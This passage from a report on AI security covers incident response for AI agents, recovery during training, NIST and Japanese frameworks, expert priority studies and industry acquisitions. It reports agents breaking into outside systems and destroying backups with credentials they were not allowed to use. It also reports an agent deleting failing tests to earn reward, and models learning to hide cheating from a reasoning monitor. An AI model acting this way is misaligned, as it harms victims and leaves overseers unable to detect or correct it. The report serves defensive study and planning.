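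A company that rents its model can't save the weights. ExecutiveGov notes that vendors may control the technical records and the means of repair, so the customer needs a contract that requires the vendor to provide evidence. SC Media's commentary suggests asking an outside evaluator for a record of each test's configuration. If the evaluator discovers a mistake months later, it can use these records to identify which customers' tests were affected.

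**Pausing similar agents.** The agencies advise automatically shutting down the affected agent's run and pausing agents like it. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, whether to suspend the others depends on severity. Copies of a model share weights, so if one has found a way around a control, another may well find it too, even if they never communicate. At Hugging Face, the agents did communicate, and stopping one would have left hundreds running.

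In conventional incidents, a company may also switch off every server that has the same flaw, but someone still has to attack each server, whereas each AI agent may repeat the behaviour unprompted. Isolating one machine may not be enough either, because an agent can act through several connected services. Responders need to withdraw its permissions in all of them. According to a contributed article in TechRadar, the agencies ask a laboratory to revoke only the credentials under its own control, so an outside victim has to cancel any others itself.

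Nobody can read 70,000 messages quickly, so investigators will probably ask a model to summarise them. A model from the same family as the agent may have learned the same mistakes and could overlook the same things. The agencies therefore want people to verify key facts and models from other families to run further checks. Clubic similarly advises running monitors from different families, so that one can correct another's false statements or supply what it missed.

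This resembles the rule that employees shouldn't investigate their own conduct, although the concern here is shared errors as much as shared interests. But different developers train on much of the same web text, so their models may still make some of the same errors. A laboratory may also be reluctant to send records of an unreleased model to a competitor's service, though it could instead use an open-weight model on its own machines.

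### Recovery that doesn't teach a model to hide

Before restarting agents, the operator should restore the weights, harness and tools from verified copies and check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It should also confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. This test is useful but fairly easy to pass, because the operator already knows what the agent did, whereas a new run may take a different route.

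The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" for incidents that happen while a developer is training a model. They say recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

Suppose a developer is training an agent to repair software and rewards it whenever the program passes its tests. The agent finds that it can delete the tests that fail. It writes this plan in its reasoning, and a monitor raises an alert. If the developer restarts training from the latest checkpoint, the agent keeps whatever it learned from being rewarded for cheating. The developer could instead go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the scoring so that deleting tests earns nothing.

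A model that is penalised whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of penalty on coding tasks. Under strong pressure from the penalty, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often. The monitor then raised fewer alerts, so the model appeared to have improved.

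A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward and using them only to find faults in the training tasks. But the developer may still keep changing the training until the alerts stop, which favours a model that evades the monitor. A separate test not used in those decisions would help show whether the behaviour itself has stopped.

This problem has no real counterpart in conventional recovery. Removing an intruder doesn't train the next one, although attackers do learn from published defences.

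### Telling the people affected

Victims often don't know that an agent has broken in. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, according to SC Media. The agencies advise operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who weren't the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders.

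Prompt notification matters because victims eventually delete the logs that record a breach. TechRadar's contributor writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. He says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, a victim in the Australian case would have had six days left before its logs of the breach were deleted, and the victims in Google's case would probably have had nothing useful left. He wants guidance for such victims because the practices are mainly for the laboratories. His recommendation that companies keep logs for longer would cost little compared with most of the others.

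After making any legally required reports, operators can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA. They should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised machines wouldn't help another laboratory prevent the same behaviour. Because these reports are voluntary, operators will probably leave out some embarrassing cases. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Another would create a five-member board to investigate major incidents, with no regulatory role, according to ExecutiveGov.

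### NIST's plan for two sets of guidance

The practices cover only control incidents. In autumn 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarises its May workshop and sets out how the agency plans to cover other AI incidents. NIST may split SP 800-61 into Part A, on attacks, and Part B, on misuse and malfunction. It considers the update a priority because, according to the report, conventional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. NIST has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. The agency also plans to look at what AI systems should log, which could lead to changes in its guide to log management.

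In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the idea behind the split at the workshop. AI is the object of an incident when someone attacks an AI system, and the subject when its use or failure causes harm. Prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning are in the first group. The second includes a model helping with a crime, making false statements, or reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

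At the engineering firm, the hostile web page would fall under Part A and the wrong load under Part B. The cause of the erased backups fits Part B, but the agent destroyed data with a password it had no right to use, so responders would also need much of Part A. In the Hugging Face case, the part that applies depends on the organisation. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion that was ordinary except for the intruder, while OpenAI had to find out why its models had behaved as they did.

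Misuse is also hard to classify. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, told the workshop that misuse becomes a security incident if a hosted model isn't supposed to answer the request. By that test, the same request for malicious code would be a security incident at one company and only misuse at another, depending on whether the company forbids it. Dividing incident response into two parts still makes sense, because finding an intruder and correcting a wrong answer take different skills. But responders won't always know at the start which part they need, so both should begin with the same steps.

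### The Coalition for Secure AI and Japan

Organisations that need a plan before NIST finishes can use other frameworks. One is *AI Incident Response* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founding members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework covers types of incident, a response plan and playbooks, which are prepared procedures for particular incidents. It also includes a chart showing who does each task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. Such a chart would help the engineering firm, where the person who can switch off the maintenance agent may not be the person who notices the missing backups.

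Japan AISI, the government's AI Safety Institute, is more concerned with whether an organisation could respond at all. Its framework, AI-IRS, assumes that incidents are inevitable. The institute considers existing frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate when nobody can see why an AI system made a decision or control its abnormal behaviour. AI-IRS therefore assesses systems on observability (whether people can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it). The institute wrote it for senior managers and policymakers as well as security teams, and says it isn't a list of best practices.

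The coalition's playbooks would be more useful during an incident, and Japan's two criteria in the months before. Under those criteria, the firm could have asked whether anyone would see its maintenance agent use an administrator's password, and whether anyone could stop the agent without shutting down the whole network.

The Japanese framework also warns that a company may suspend far more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident has spread. The American advice to pause similar agents could lead to this. For a hospital that relies on AI to schedule operations, a complete shutdown could do more harm than the original fault. Better records let an operator pause only the agents that share the faulty model, tool or permission, rather than having to choose between stopping everything and leaving some of the affected agents running.

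## How a product or research organisation chooses an area

A company with one spare security engineer, or a university group with a year's funding, can't do serious work in all four areas. Such an organisation also can't choose by the severity of the threats alone, because it may have no way to study or stop the worst ones. For example, theft of a leading model's weights could do far more damage than refund fraud, but a web shop that rents its model has no weights to protect.

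### Six criteria

The table scores each area from 1 (unfavourable) to 3 (favourable) for an organisation that doesn't train its own large models. The scores are the author's judgement, not measurements.

| Criterion | Data security | Vulnerability management | Threat intelligence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the needed data | 3: its own files and permissions | 3: testers create it by attacking | 1: AI providers and victims hold most of it | 2: it has tool-call records, but rarely a model's activations |
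| Power to act on a finding | 3: it can close a folder the same day | 2: it can restrict tools, but not retrain a rented model | 1: other people usually have to act | 3: it can hold a payment or stop an agent |
| Speed of measuring success | 2: access is quick to test, poisoning isn't | 3: attack success rates before and after a repair | 1: nobody sees the attacks that a warning prevented | 2: it can count false alarms, but not missed attacks |
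| Independence from model developers | 2: full for files, none for a rented model's training data | 2: it can test alone, but developers may limit queries | 1: providers choose what to share | 2: some providers show only a summary of the reasoning |
| Survival as models improve | 3: better models find badly protected files faster | 1: known attacks stop working, and AI takes over routine tests | 2: attackers remain, but AI can sort the reports | 2: agents need more watching, but some methods may fail |
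| Room left by general security vendors | 1: long-established products | 2: automated tests are common, skilled testers aren't | 2: many feeds, but little on AI misuse | 1: several large vendors sell it |

The scores only rank the areas, so their total would be meaningless. A single low score can rule an area out. For example, a start-up can't produce much threat intelligence without evidence of attacks, however useful that intelligence would be. But an AI provider would score 3 for access, because it can examine the accounts of people who misuse its models.

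The effect of better models is probably the hardest criterion to judge. None of Peters-Gill and colleagues' planted attacks worked on undefended GPT-5.5 agents, so a product that blocked only those attacks would have had nothing to block. Defences are still needed against attackers who adapt, but a company that sells a fixed list of attacks would have to replace it with each new model. File permissions are a safer investment because they matter more as assistants get better at searching.

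How to read the last row depends on who is choosing. A start-up wants few competitors, but a company that only needs protection should read the row in reverse, because it benefits when its existing supplier already sells that protection.

General vendors cover much of AI security. Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity* (2025) pairs conventional security products with AI versions. Scanners for open-source packages correspond to scanners for downloaded models, application tests to automated attacks on models, and web firewalls to filters for prompts and answers. Data loss prevention extends to what staff paste into chatbots. The comparison has no counterpart for threat intelligence. Cisco sells the AI versions and argues that AI needs purpose-built security, but even if it does, customers may not need a specialist supplier.

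### Who is responsible and who is exposed

An organisation also needs to know which problems other people expect it to solve. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put this question to 272 experts in a Delphi study. Participants in such a study answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing others' reasons. This one ran three rounds from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks. One of the risks was weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them, in which 103 participants claimed expertise.

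For nearly all the risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power or data seemed fairly safe from most risks, but attacks on AI systems were among the exceptions. The finance and insurance sector stood out as highly vulnerable to such attacks.

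Some participants disputed the majority view on security. One called it "wrong-headed" to hold model developers primarily responsible, because the weakness lies in the whole system and whoever deploys it has to manage its security. Another expert objected to rating users as highly vulnerable, arguing that users may suffer the harm but attackers reach developers and deployers first.

For a company that rents its model, the objection about deployers fits the technical evidence better, because only the company decides which files and tools to connect to the model. Saeri and colleagues' responsibility rating combined the duty to act, the ability to act and the extent to which an actor causes the harm. A high rating for developers therefore doesn't mean they can fix every problem, and a deployer that waited for them would leave its own share of the work undone.

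The panel was also unrepresentative. Many members were recruited through professional networks or volunteered, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Their ratings are better evidence of whom specialists expect to act than of who would be liable in court.

### What experts want done first

Irregular, RAND and several partners asked what the field as a whole should do first. Gekker and colleagues held preliminary interviews with five of the 30 experts they invited and listed 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven more experts estimated the effort involved, and two researchers counted the public projects already under way.

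The top tens are as published, but the areas are again the author's judgement. A dash marks a priority that doesn't fall mainly into any of the four.

| Rank | Most important | Area | Most cost-effective | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | – | Hub for AI security resources | – |
| 2 | Information and incident sharing | Threat intelligence | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | Vulnerability management |
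| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | – | Incident response playbooks | – |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Data security | Risk management framework for agents | – |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | – | Threat models of AI attacking its own infrastructure | Vulnerability management |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | – | Information and incident sharing | Threat intelligence |
| 7 | Assessment and auditing protocols | Vulnerability management | AI security standards | – |
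| 8 | Tamper-proof module for weights | Data security | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society | – |
| 9 | Formal verification (mathematical proof) of security properties | Vulnerability management | Standard taxonomy | – |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | – | Government background checks for sensitive staff | Data security |

The lists differ because the second one favours work that is easy and that few people are doing:

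$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

The team converted the importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counts ten times as much as the next one down. Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance and the resource hub 8.75. But the formula's denominator was several hundred times as large for confidential computing as for the hub, so its cost-effectiveness was 0.02, compared with 2.29 for the hub. A small group could build the hub, whereas the secure processors for confidential computing need chip makers and years of work.

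Information sharing's ranks, second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, belong to two different projects that the team later merged. A proposal that governments share threat intelligence with AI laboratories ranked second for importance but scored just 0.14 for cost-effectiveness. Writing protocols for reporting incidents ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness, with a score of 0.59. An organisation that picked information sharing because of its high rank on both lists could end up with a project that did well on only one.

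The published cost-effectiveness list also leaves out the project with the second-highest score, assessment and auditing protocols, because the team had already included it among the most important priorities and wanted to cover more topics.

Small differences in rank mean little. If one of the 14 experts had raised a rating from 4 to 5, that project's average importance would have risen by at least 6.4 points, more than the 5.9 points between first and fifth place. A project's cost-effectiveness score falls when other people start similar work. A project with one existing effort loses a third of its score when a second begins. Incident response playbooks ranked third, but the US agencies have since published their October 2026 practices, so another general playbook would now add less.

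Two priorities appear on both lists, leaving 18 distinct ones. Ten fit none of the four areas, four belong to vulnerability management, three to data security and one to threat intelligence. Many of the ten need a government or the cooperation of a whole industry. Secure code generation protects ordinary software, but it is listed because Gekker and colleagues use a broader definition of AI security that includes some uses of AI for defence.

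None of the panel's priorities falls mainly under monitoring, although the risk framework for agents includes it. That is a poor reason for a company to neglect monitoring, because the panel was choosing work for the field rather than deciding how to protect a particular assistant.

Three of the study's authors work for Irregular, two of them co-founders with shares in the company. They disclose that four recommendations match services Irregular sells: red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, public-private partnerships and security standards. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents and could gain from the recommendations on governing agents.

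RAND had independent reviewers check the paper. They had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the disclosures first. RAND asked them whether the method could favour the authors' companies and whether the evidence supported the advice. This review is a safeguard, but it can't supply the views of experts who declined to take part or weren't invited. A reader can allow for the remaining bias by crossing out the four recommendations that match Irregular's services and seeing whether the choice of area changes.

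### Who has bought the specialists

Purchases of AI security firms show where larger companies expect demand. In 2024 Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models and filtered their traffic. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Cato Networks bought Aim Security, which had found EchoLeak.

Fortinet bought Virtue AI in August 2026 for automated testing and runtime protection, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). In September, Kiteworks bought Bonfy.AI, which classifies sensitive data as staff use it in AI tools (Infosecurity Magazine's September *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026)).

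In November CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Dreadnode, which tests AI systems automatically, and Fiddler AI, which evaluates agents before launch and tracks their behaviour afterwards. According to the announcement, quoted in RTTNews' *CrowdStrike To Buy Dreadnode, Fiddler AI To Boost AI Trust* (2026), CrowdStrike's Guardian product will protect agents from attack, while Fiddler will check that they behaved as intended.

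Some buyers build AI or supply tools to AI developers. In October Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology protects sensitive data in hardware while AI processes it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's next roundup. Anaconda, which runs a platform for AI developers, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance features (SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026)).

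The label "AI security" makes the market look bigger than it is. Infosecurity Magazine applies it to Varonis, which Proofpoint agreed to buy for $6.3 billion, but Varonis had sold data security for years before chatbots became common. Cohere, an AI developer, plans to buy Aisle, which uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software (BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*), a different business from securing AI systems.

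These purchases suggest that many customers will get AI security as part of a larger product. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI security is a separate discipline, because large security companies often buy small ones. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counted 37 cybersecurity deals of all kinds in October alone. A purchase may even mean that the buyer lacked the necessary knowledge, which would suggest that the discipline is separate.

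The cloud security company Upwind bought the AI security startup Aegis nine months after it was founded. Aegis reportedly had no customers or revenue, but market sources put the price at about $30 million in shares, according to Globes' *Upwind acquires Israeli AI security startup Aegis* (2026). Upwind was presumably paying for technology and people. It put the two founders in charge of a new AI security laboratory, so they still do specialised work within a general security company.

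### A company that buys in a model

Suppose the engineering firm can spare one security engineer for three months to protect its rented assistant. Data security is the best place to start, because the firm controls its own files and the assistant can open many of them.

In the first month, the engineer lists the folders that all staff can open and restricts those that should be private. She then signs in as a junior employee and asks the assistant for 50 facts that this employee shouldn't know, such as the price in a current bid. If it reveals 12, she traces each one to a file or an out-of-date index, fixes the permissions and asks again. The count should fall to zero. She can measure progress within days, without help from the model's developer.

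Permissions don't stop prompt injection, so in the second month the engineer adds the approval step for mail to new addresses and tests it with hostile messages. In the third month, she sets up the firm's existing monitoring product to receive the assistant's tool calls. For threat intelligence, the firm can join an industry group or rely on its supplier's warnings.

If the web shop's assistant sees few private records but can issue refunds, the main risk is a harmful action, so the shop should instead begin with vulnerability management and put the refund limit into the tool's code. An assistant that makes thousands of payments overnight also needs monitoring from the first day, because nobody would be awake to notice a mistake.

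### A start-up that builds a security product

Two founders want to sell protection for AI agents. They have no evidence from attacks, which rules out threat intelligence, and several large vendors already sell automated tests. The monitoring market is crowded too, but they could still specialise in monitoring agents that make payments for banks and use models from several providers.

No single model provider sees all of these agents, and the bank's general security vendor may not have the harness's records. The start-up could combine the bank's records from all its agents and compare each payment with the original request. The Delphi panel considered finance highly vulnerable, which suggests that banks may be interested, though it doesn't show that they would pay.

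The founders need a bank's records before they can build a good product, so they should look for a partner first. Aegis worked with Upwind for several months before the sale. The bank could replay a month of old sessions with 20 attacks added, then count the attacks the product catches and the ordinary payments it holds. If the agents make 2,000 payments a day, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would give staff ten payments a day to check. At 5% they would have 100, and the bank would probably switch the product off.

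The biggest commercial risk is that the bank's existing vendor adds the same feature at no extra charge. The founders should ask early whether the bank would pay for their product alongside the one it has. They also shouldn't count on a sale like Aegis's, because failed start-ups rarely make the news, which makes such sales look more common than they are.

### A small research group

Three university researchers with a modest computing budget would probably do best in vulnerability management, because they can run open-weight models on their own machines and repeat an attack as often as their budget allows. The work doesn't require customers, live traffic or a developer's permission.

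Monitoring is a reasonable second choice. The group could train probes on an open-weight model, but without real traffic it couldn't measure their precision. It could afford research on data poisoning if it fine-tuned existing models, but it couldn't afford to train dozens of models from scratch, as Souly and colleagues did.

Within vulnerability management, the group should avoid collecting jailbreaks for current models, since developers may block them before a journal publishes the paper. Methods last longer, so it could study how much effort testers should put into adapting their attacks before calling a defence adequate. This would contribute to the red-teaming specifications that ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and a university group has no testing service to sell. It could also try to replicate Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair for agents that pass work to one another, which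 would be valuable even if the repair failed.

The group can judge its success by whether another team gets the same result and whether developers or standards bodies adopt the method. If the group finds a flaw that also affects commercial models, it will depend on their developers to fix them, so it should find out where to report flaws before it starts testing.
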